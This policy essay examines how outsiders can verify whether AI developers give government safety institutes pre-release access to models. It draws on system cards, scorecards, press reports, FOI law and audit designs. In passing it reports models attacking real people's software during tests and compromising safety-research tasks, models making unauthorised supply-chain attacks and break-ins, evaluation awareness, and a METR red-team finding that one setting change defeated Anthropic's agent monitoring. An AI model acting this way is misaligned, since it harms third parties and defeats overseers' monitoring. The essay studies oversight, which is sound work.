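UK AISI tested Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", an attack on a company network, in eight of ten attempts. On "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. It didn't complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside them, and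 that it was about as good at this as Mythos 5.

In the summary at the front of the card, though, Anthropic wrote that the model's cyber abilities "fall short of Mythos 5". Both judgements can be right, because the tests were different. Several of Anthropic's tests measured whether a model could turn a software flaw into a working attack. With flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 trials and Mythos 5 in 221. In UK AISI's ranges, the model had to move through a network by exploiting problems such as outdated software and reused passwords. Someone who read only the summary would not know that the institute had rated the two models as similar. Anthropic deserves credit for quoting the findings in full, since a paraphrase could easily have hidden the difference.

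Anthropic still selected what to quote. A reader can't tell whether UK AISI sent other cyber findings, and the quoted passage gives no dates of access. Anthropic also describes the tested model as "an earlier snapshot", while UK AISI refers to "early checkpoints". The difference may just be loose wording, but an auditor would want to know whether the institute tested one version or several, and how close they were to the released model.

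UK AISI's other publications allow a small check on the quotation. In April, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, with the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 5 completed it in eight of ten, so it looks odd that the institute, quoted in the Opus 5 card, calls the result comparable with Mythos Preview's. The gap could be due to chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. UK AISI may also have retested Mythos Preview after April, or it may have been comparing the average number of steps. A separate report by the institute might settle the question, but its list of posts up to 26 October has none named for Opus 5.

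### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's internal safety rules rate a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached this level. It later decided that Astra had, and OODAloop quoted the company as calling Astra the first model to receive the designation.

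UK AISI then provided a check that didn't depend on OpenAI's account. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold.

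This is good evidence for the rating, but mainly for the second way of reaching it. Zero Energy is one simulated network, so the test can't show that either model could break into many real systems. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. UK AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, according to its accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results can't show how well those safeguards work.

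According to Constantin, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The institute's dates also establish that it had access before release, regardless of what the company wrote in the card. Testing ended four days before the launch, which would have left little time to act on a surprising result.

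SecureBio, the non-profit that tests models for biological risks, published a fuller record of its work on the same model. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. It also explains which safeguards each version had. With its external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade the screening meant to catch biological misuse. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI fixed a problem and that an outsider checked the fix, which UK AISI had been unable to do with GPT-5.5. SecureBio released this summary two weeks after the launch, so publishing the dates doesn't have to interfere with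 a company's plans.

A reader should also repeat the comparison a few weeks after a model's release, because the institute may publish its findings later than the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes a section on UK AISI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and another on the institute's tests of how easily others can monitor the model. The institute's own account wasn't available until 28 September, after the launch, when it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

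### Claude Mythos 5.2 and a model without a name

UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. The institute used a pre-release version with safeguards off, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's account therefore shows that Anthropic supplied this model early.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), examines the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic had used tools that look inside a model to judge whether it internally treated a situation as a test and let this affect an important choice. The company reported this in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema argues that Anthropic's wording makes it hard to tell how common this awareness was, and that the company gave little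 or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to trust the card's other results about behaviour. If UK AISI published comparable figures from its own tests, readers could at least see whether the two sets of figures agreed.

The same UK AISI report lists another tested model only as DERWENT. 凤凰网科技 noted that the institute had not said which company made it. Readers can't match the model with a system card until someone reveals its name.

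### Six entries side by side

The table includes 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said in July it had given to the US government before release. It covers xAI's Grok series as a whole because UK AISI's list up to 26 October has no post named after any Grok model. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Model | Tester | Version | Dates of test | Company's account | Institute's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
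| Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI | Early checkpoints | None with the cyber findings | Card of 24 July quotes the findings | No post named for it by 26 October | Company only |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Safeguards off in the Zero Energy test | — | Card of 3 September has two sections on UK AISI's tests | Posts of 28 September and 1 December | Both |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Pre-release, safeguards off | 10–13 November | Card of 17 November; "Critical" rating | Report of 1 December | Institute confirms early access |
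| Claude Mythos 5.2 | UK AISI | Pre-release, safeguards off | — | Card covers Anthropic's own awareness tests | Report of 2 December | Institute confirms early access |
| Google 3.5 Flash Cyber | US government | Pre-release | — | Google says it gave access | CAISI's published total names no models | Company only |
| xAI's Grok series | — | — | — | Agreement with CAISI since May 2026 | No UK AISI post named for a Grok model by 26 October | Neither confirmed |

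The Google and xAI rows are weak evidence of whether the companies shared their models. Google said it had given the model to the government, which could mean CAISI or another agency. xAI's agreement with CAISI makes testing likely, but it doesn't prove that CAISI received a particular model. UK AISI may have tested both companies' models and reported the results in posts with more general titles, or kept them private. It also said in December that it expected to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the absence of Google's and xAI's models from that report doesn't suggest that the companies refused access.

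The comparison therefore works best for companies whose models UK AISI chooses to write about. A reader could easily think better of OpenAI than of Google just because the institute wrote more about OpenAI, even if both companies shared the same amount of data.

### The Norwegian analysis of Anthropic's system card

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that readers often can't rerun a company's tests, which they might hope to do when there is no institute report. The Norwegian research organisation's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how open and checkable the documents were and didn't test the models.

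The centre found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal test software or unpublished methods. Others needed settings that customers can't use or a lot of computing power. By the time Simula described the analysis, the American export controls had also taken both models off the market.

The researchers found similar problems at OpenAI and Google. They thought Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test material had leaked into the training data, but they criticised it for no longer disclosing some details about such leaks.

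Their sharpest criticism concerned a result from UK AISI. The institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula describes as working against attempts to test and evaluate the model. Anthropic included the finding in the card but did not draw attention to it, and placed it under a reassuring headline. The researchers called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Readers who find an institute's result in a company's card should therefore read the result itself before the company's summary of it. UK AISI had also published background to this result in an April post about how it tests whether models would sabotage safety research.

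The researchers also reported that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying users. This makes outsiders' reruns harder to interpret, because a score lower than the one in the card could mean either that the company exaggerated or that the safeguard affected the rerun.

An institute with private access can avoid some of these problems by repeating one or two of a company's most important tests with the company's settings and publishing whether it got similar numbers. Readers still couldn't reproduce the results, but they would no longer have to rely on the company alone.

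### Scoring companies from public documents

Checking one model at a time is slow and doesn't show how a whole industry behaves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company shares information with governments.

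The researchers used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a point where a company's documents showed that it had met the indicator. The two agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%.

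These percentages depend a good deal on how the researchers built the rubric. Four indicators cover ways to identify AI-generated audio and images. Eight of the companies made no models that produce either, yet received all four points, which added 13 percentage points to each of their scores. Some commitments also have more indicators than others, and the average falls to 49% if each commitment counts equally.

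The scores for information sharing are more relevant here.

| Indicator | Companies that scored |
|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for developing shared safety standards | 16 of 16 |
| The forum shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |

OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100% on this commitment and were the only companies to get the point for sharing with government. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft scored 75%. Four companies scored 50% and the other six scored 25%. Every company received at least one point because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers didn't treat membership as proof of sharing with government because they found no evidence that companies gave the institute non-public information through the consortium.

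The study's scores are for the end of 2024, and some are now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the government point through their MOUs with the US institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed agreements with the institute in May 2026, so the same standard would now give Google and Microsoft a point each. If nothing else had changed, Google's total would rise to 80% and Microsoft's to 76.7%. The study didn't cover xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments.

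The Foundation Model Transparency Index inspired Wang and colleagues' approach and is the closest to it in method among related scorecards. It scores developers on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use in society. It is better for tracking change because it is repeated every year, but it measures public openness, so a good score wouldn't show that a company had sent anything to a safety institute.

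### Disclosure and sharing

Wang and colleagues' method has the same weakness with confidential sharing. A company that gives every new model to an institute without disclosing it gets no point for sharing with government. Halden, the invented developer, gets the point under the standard the researchers applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, because it signs and announces an MOU that allows access, even though it never sends a model.

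Wang and colleagues rejected some unsupported claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but they gave it no credit because they required sharing beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but it got no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. A specific but false claim would probably still pass, because the researchers had no way to verify what the documents said.

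They acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and that some companies may lack the authority to reveal what they have shared with a government. But they think it is fair to judge public promises on public evidence, especially when the companies say they support transparency. Using only the companies' own documents also lets each company improve its score by publishing more. They argue that most companies could publish more without harming their security or finances, and they want future commitments to require public progress reports, for instance after six months.

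This is a reasonable defence of the study as a measure of openness, but a zero still isn't evidence that a company withheld something. The problem has probably grown since 2024, because some American testing is now classified and a company may not be allowed to describe it.

Asking the companies directly doesn't solve the problem, because the answers still come from the companies. In 2024 MIT Technology Review contacted the first seven signatories, and six replied with brief accounts of what they had done. Wang and colleagues note that the magazine found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on technical work such as testing and watermarking.

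Scorers could get closer to measuring sharing by recording separately whether a company has an agreement, whether it says it shared a particular model, and whether an institute confirms this. They could have done so for two companies by the end of 2024, because the British and American institutes had published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both evaluations are better evidence of sharing than an MOU, but the study excluded them because it didn't allow outside sources.

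## How withheld access became known

Companies seldom announce that they didn't share a model, and an institute that wasn't given access has reasons not to say so. The public has mostly learned of these cases from journalists, often after the model was already in use.

### The first complaints, in 2024

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said AI companies had agreed to let governments test new models before release. Nearly six months later, Politico reported that this was mostly not happening. Its sources said that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without first giving them to the UK's safety institute. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without pre-release testing by the institute. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to pre-release access.

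Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out, and that the company was working with the institute on how to do it. In June 2024 Anthropic said UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, so Anthropic's sharing started late. It's hard to call the delay a breach, because the summit's published statement listed no models and set no deadlines.

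### Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called that version experimental. It published a short model card in April. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI was among the outside bodies that checked its models. It also told TIME magazine that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release. Google disclosed this five months after the release, in answer to a journalist.

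The letter's case was stronger on openness than on access. Under the Seoul text, companies should explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks, "if at all". They should also assess risks before deployment and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", but this doesn't oblige them to give UK AISI a model early. The meaning of "release" was also debatable. Google didn't declare the model generally available until June, so a test in May would have come after the public could use the model but before its official launch.

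### Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with strict safeguards. Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards for cybersecurity and life sciences work, went only to vetted users. The launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, mentions outside testing but not UK AISI.

A careful reader of the system card could also have noticed on the first day that UK AISI seemed to be missing, but couldn't have known why. In the section on external testing, Anthropic thanked the testers without naming them. The contents page lists four evaluations of cyber ability, and none is a simulated network that UK AISI had used on Claude Opus 5. A review of the card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, mentions work by METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, none of which is a government institute.

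About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it (summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the newspaper's sources were people familiar with the matter, who described concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

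The British government neither confirmed nor denied the report. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* has the fullest version of this statement. Anthropic didn't reply to ITPro's questions.

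UK AISI could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, and Fable has the same weights as Mythos. But when Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. A test of Fable's hacking skills would therefore have partly measured Opus 4.8. The institute would also have found any flaw too late for Anthropic to fix it before the launch.

### The White House request

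On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) collects the responses to the Financial Times story. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment on the request, and the White House press office did not respond to Politico or Bloomberg. But Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged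 on the record the story's main claim, that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, publicly confirmed that UK AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

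| Date in 2026 | Event | Who disclosed it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations | Anthropic | Yes |
| Before 1 September | UK AISI gets no access to Mythos 5.1 | Unnamed sources, in the Financial Times by 9 September; then UK AISI's director | Yes, by 25 September |
| Before 3 September | UK AISI tests GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release | OpenAI and the Cabinet Office | Yes |
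| 22 September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna go on release | The companies | Yes, but not whether UK AISI had them first |
| Unknown | The White House asks both companies to hold models back | Unnamed sources, in Politico on 24 September; an unnamed British official the next day | No |
| By 11 October | The White House drops the request | Unnamed sources, in the Telegraph; then Narayan | By Britain only |
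| 12 October | Britain says early access will continue | Narayan | Yes |

The length of the interruption is uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it at 17 days, which matches the gap between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, but the date of the request isn't public. If the request also caused UK AISI to miss Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days, from that model's release to the news of the reversal.

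It also isn't clear what happened with the September releases. The subheading of *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic declined to submit. But the article relies on Politico's report of the request, which doesn't establish what either company did about a particular model. By November the institute was again testing new models from both companies before release.

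### Possible reasons

Anthropic gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. Several outlets quoted its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organizations" and that the company was working with the government to widen access. This limit on who could use the product doesn't explain why a government tester was left out. Ticong points out that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations.

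The White House request is the most likely explanation. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with it so far. As early as July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1. A policy that covered "every new frontier model" should have affected both, unless American officials had finished reviewing Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

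Anthropic may also have withheld access because of the institute's own findings. In July the institute had caught Mythos 5 attacking real people's software during a test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) put the two events together in its headline. The article noted that Anthropic had not linked them, though readers could easily conclude that the company was avoiding a critic. A less sinister explanation is that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after the July incident while it tightened its controls, as Ticong reports, and that pause may have covered UK AISI.

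### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Britain's published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention access to models, so the public can't read the terms that govern it or tell whether Anthropic broke them on 1 September. It did if the terms promised UK AISI access to every major model before release, but not if they left the choice to Anthropic or made an exception for requests from the US government.

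The White House's request was reportedly not an order, but after that summer's export controls, Anthropic might not have felt free to refuse.

The episode shows that a company can sincerely say it shares its models with the institute and then stop because a third party asked it to. No agreement between Anthropic and Britain could bind the White House, but one could require the company to tell the institute promptly when it withholds a model at a government's request, and allow the institute to publish that fact. The public could then have learned at Mythos 5.1's launch that the model had been withheld from the institute.

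Critics disagreed about what Britain should do. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A law would settle whether a company had a duty to share, but it might leave an American company facing conflicting British and American orders, and the company could decide not to sell the model in Britain. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected access to be withheld again and called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

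Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that British officials feared Washington alone would end up conducting such reviews. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety. He said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, so excluding it from the first review could mean weaker testing for everyone.

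Narayan was cautious about how long the restored access would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Journalists' sources

The press was by far the fastest channel in 2026. The Financial Times took about a week to reveal something that neither Anthropic nor the British government had announced. Reporters can keep sources anonymous, compare several people's accounts and question a company directly, as TIME did with Google.

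But sources choose what to reveal. British officials had a reason to talk about Mythos 5.1 because they wanted their access back. They also knew what to complain about, because Anthropic had shared earlier models and they expected the next one. Officials have no such expectation of a developer that has never shared anything, so it may never appear in such a story. People outside a company would also be unlikely to notice a model that it used internally and never announced.

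Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. At least six outlets covered the Financial Times story within two days, but they mostly retold it, so readers of all six still had only one original source. The Next Web said it hadn't verified the report. The White House story was better supported because unnamed officials from two governments with opposing interests confirmed it.

Details can also change in the retelling. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. In The Next Web's version, it was the first time anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Google's statement about Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicts The Next Web's version, and Politico's 2024 report about Claude 3 casts doubt on Jones's.

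### Parliament

Members of both Houses can put written questions to ministers. The answers are useful evidence because they are public, dated and attributable to a named minister. Ministers must correct mistakes and are expected to resign if they knowingly mislead Parliament. A good question asks for a single fact, such as "On what date did the AI Security Institute first receive access to Claude Mythos 5.1?"

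A minister can refuse to answer if the reply would be too expensive to compile, reveal commercial secrets or harm national security, but evasion is probably more common. The Cabinet Office's September statement, for example, was accurate but described the testing of a different company's model. Timing is also a problem, because the House of Commons usually breaks for party conferences from mid-September into October, when most of the 2026 dispute took place.

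Select committees can go further by calling witnesses and asking for documents. The most direct parliamentary attempt to establish what UK AISI had received came from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2024, after the Politico story. In its final report on the governance of AI, the committee asked the next government to say:

- which models the institute had tested before release, and how
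- what it had found, in summary
- whether developers had changed their models as a result
- which developers had refused access, and why

A full reply would have answered most of an outsider's questions about access. But Parliament dissolved two days later for a general election, leaving the request to a new government. Committees also have little power over companies abroad. They can invite an executive from San Francisco to give evidence but have no practical way to make one come.

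### Freedom-of-information requests

UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers it. Anyone can ask for its records, and the department normally has 20 working days to reply. If someone had asked about Mythos 5.1 on 9 September, the answer would have been due on 7 October, four days before the reversal became public. Requests are slower than newspaper reporting, but a successful one produces the original document, such as an email declining to share a model.

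The Act has several exemptions that a department could use to withhold such an email.

| Exemption | What it might cover | Must the department weigh the public interest under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Information received in confidence | Technical details that a developer sent the institute | No |
| Material from or about the security agencies | Advice from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | No |
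| Commercial interests | A company's release plans | Yes |
| International relations | Messages between London and Washington | Yes |
| National security | Findings about how well a model can hack | Yes |
| Policy being developed | Advice to ministers on how to respond | Yes |

A department can also refuse a request that would take too long to answer, and in some cases can even decline to confirm whether it holds the information. A requester who asks for "all correspondence with Anthropic" will probably run into several of these obstacles. The requester would do better to ask how many models UK AISI received before release in a given quarter, or when it got access to a model already on sale, because these facts reveal little that a competitor or an attacker could use.

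The unpublished access agreements may be the most valuable documents to request. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's deal with the airline Ryanair, the Information Tribunal held that a contract negotiated between two parties isn't normally information that one "received" from the other. The department might therefore be unable to rely on the exemption for information received in confidence, and would have to argue that secrecy served the public interest. It could still win that argument, especially over terms that concern security. But even a redacted version might show whether the company had promised access to every model or only to those it chose.

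Information requests don't cover a company's own files. If Anthropic decided in an internal meeting to withhold Mythos 5.1 and never wrote to the British government about it, UK AISI would hold no record of the reason.

### Staff who speak out

Employees at a developer may know when it decided to withhold a model, who asked it to and what the alternatives were. Staff at an institute know what access they expected and when they stopped expecting it. Either group could settle questions that outsiders have been guessing at, but both usually have confidentiality duties, and whistleblower laws don't protect every disclosure.

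People who do speak publicly may have other concerns. Jones reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His reported remarks were about the race towards superintelligence and didn't mention UK AISI's access. A researcher who trains models may not know which governments receive them, since a small policy or legal team could handle that.

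De Zoete's acknowledgement was unusual because it came from a named person in charge of the institute that did not get access. It omitted what Anthropic had promised and what reason it had given the institute in private, which an auditor would most want to know.

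## Independent auditors with access to confidential records

An auditor with permission from the company and the institute could read documents that neither journalists nor Parliament have seen. She would learn from the agreement between them what the company had to share. She could compare the company's log of what it sent with the institute's log of what it received to tell what arrived and when. She would also need the company's internal evaluations, because a result that the company never sent won't be in either log.

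Even a company that wants to report everything can miss something. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for the non-profit METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An institute that received the July account would have had an accurate description of three break-ins but no way to know about the fourth.

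### Three designs

Researchers have proposed several ways to give outsiders this kind of access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews of whether a company follows its own published policy for managing severe risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes broader audits, in which experts would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) argues for placing outside assessors in a developer's offices.

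| | Compliance review | Frontier AI audit | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ranges from organisation charts and board minutes to staff interviews, system logs and evaluation results | Model internals, training processes, use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews | The same as employees who do similar work; the company must give a reason for refusing anything else |
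| Independence | Preferably a reviewer that sells the company no other services | Auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs | Both sides agree on independence rules beforehand, and the assessor keeps editorial control |
| Output | Ranges from nothing public to a detailed report | A standard report that gives its level of assurance; the board gets the full version | A detailed public report at least every quarter, and a published response from the company |
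| Main costs | Reviewers' fees, and the time of managers, lawyers and staff | Auditors' fees, plus new spending on accreditation and research | Vetting, equipment, office space and staff time; the assessors' side bears relatively more |

The broad audit fits a sharing claim best, because it covers a company's safety claims in general. A compliance review would check a promise to an institute only if the company's safety framework included it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors start with how a company monitors, restricts and tests the AI it uses internally, so checking data sharing would have to be added to their duties. All three designs focus on access to the company, but an auditor of a sharing claim also needs the institute's log.

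### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one particular system. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

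Halden sent the institute only the ten failures from its twelve power-grid tests. An AAL-1 auditor might ask Halden for its results, receive those ten, and confirm that the institute had them. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to find the other two by looking at records Halden hadn't prepared for her. If Halden's managers had deleted the two results and altered the related records, it might take an AAL-4 audit to find out. A company could therefore leave out its worst results and still get a clean report at a low level, and a reader who doesn't know the level could easily take the report as proof that nothing was missing.

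The paper also says audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance after a company changes its model. A finding about past sharing lasts longer, because a model update in April doesn't change whether Halden sent a file on 12 March.

### Turning a promise into checks

A commitment to "share findings with the institute" is too vague to audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating such commitments into controls, which are specific steps that a reviewer can mark as done or not done. Halden's controls could require a named employee to record every completed test, and someone to send each result to the institute within 14 days and file its reply. The reviewer would then test a random selection of the controls.

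Auditors also need sufficiently detailed evidence. A reviewer who sees only organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers could establish that Halden has a policy of sharing results, but not that anyone follows it. Interviews and internal messages reveal more about daily practice. Homewood and colleagues also list inquiries to outside parties, which they rate as low in confidentiality. Asking an institute which results it received may therefore be one of the least risky steps in a review, provided that neither the results nor the list of them is classified.

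The minimalist version would disclose only that a review had taken place. This would be almost useless to outsiders, because a company could announce that it had been reviewed even if the review had found half the company's results missing.

### Assessors inside the company

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

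That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine OpenAI's infrastructure data. But they could ask how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts it gave them, and they requested a fuller set. Outside testers can also ask for more material, but assessors in the building can compare the company's answers with what they see staff doing.

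Anthropic has since made the arrangement continuous. Six METR employees now work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. In the September essay that announced the commitment, Dario Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should verify that companies follow their safety "practices and commitments". That wording could cover a promise to a government safety institute, if METR and Anthropic choose to interpret it that way.

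### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A METR review from October 2026 shows how much confidential evidence can change a judgement. In August, Anthropic had issued its *Risk Report* (2026), with redactions in the public version. Part of the report argues that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed that argument using the internal version.

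Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

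The review was fairly limited. The reviewers relied only on the internal report, without the employee-like access that METR staff were then starting to get, so they too depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

Even a careful outsider reading the public report could have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did. Redactions can have this effect even when a company makes them for good reasons. Examples of an agent evading a monitor could help an attacker, while examples of the monitor catching an agent are usually harmless, so a company that removes only dangerous details will tend to remove bad news.

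The same bias can affect readers' judgment of any sharing claim when they rely on system cards, institute reports or scorecards like Wang and colleagues'. Readers should treat a good result from these documents as provisional, since they can't tell how much information is missing or whether it would change their minds.

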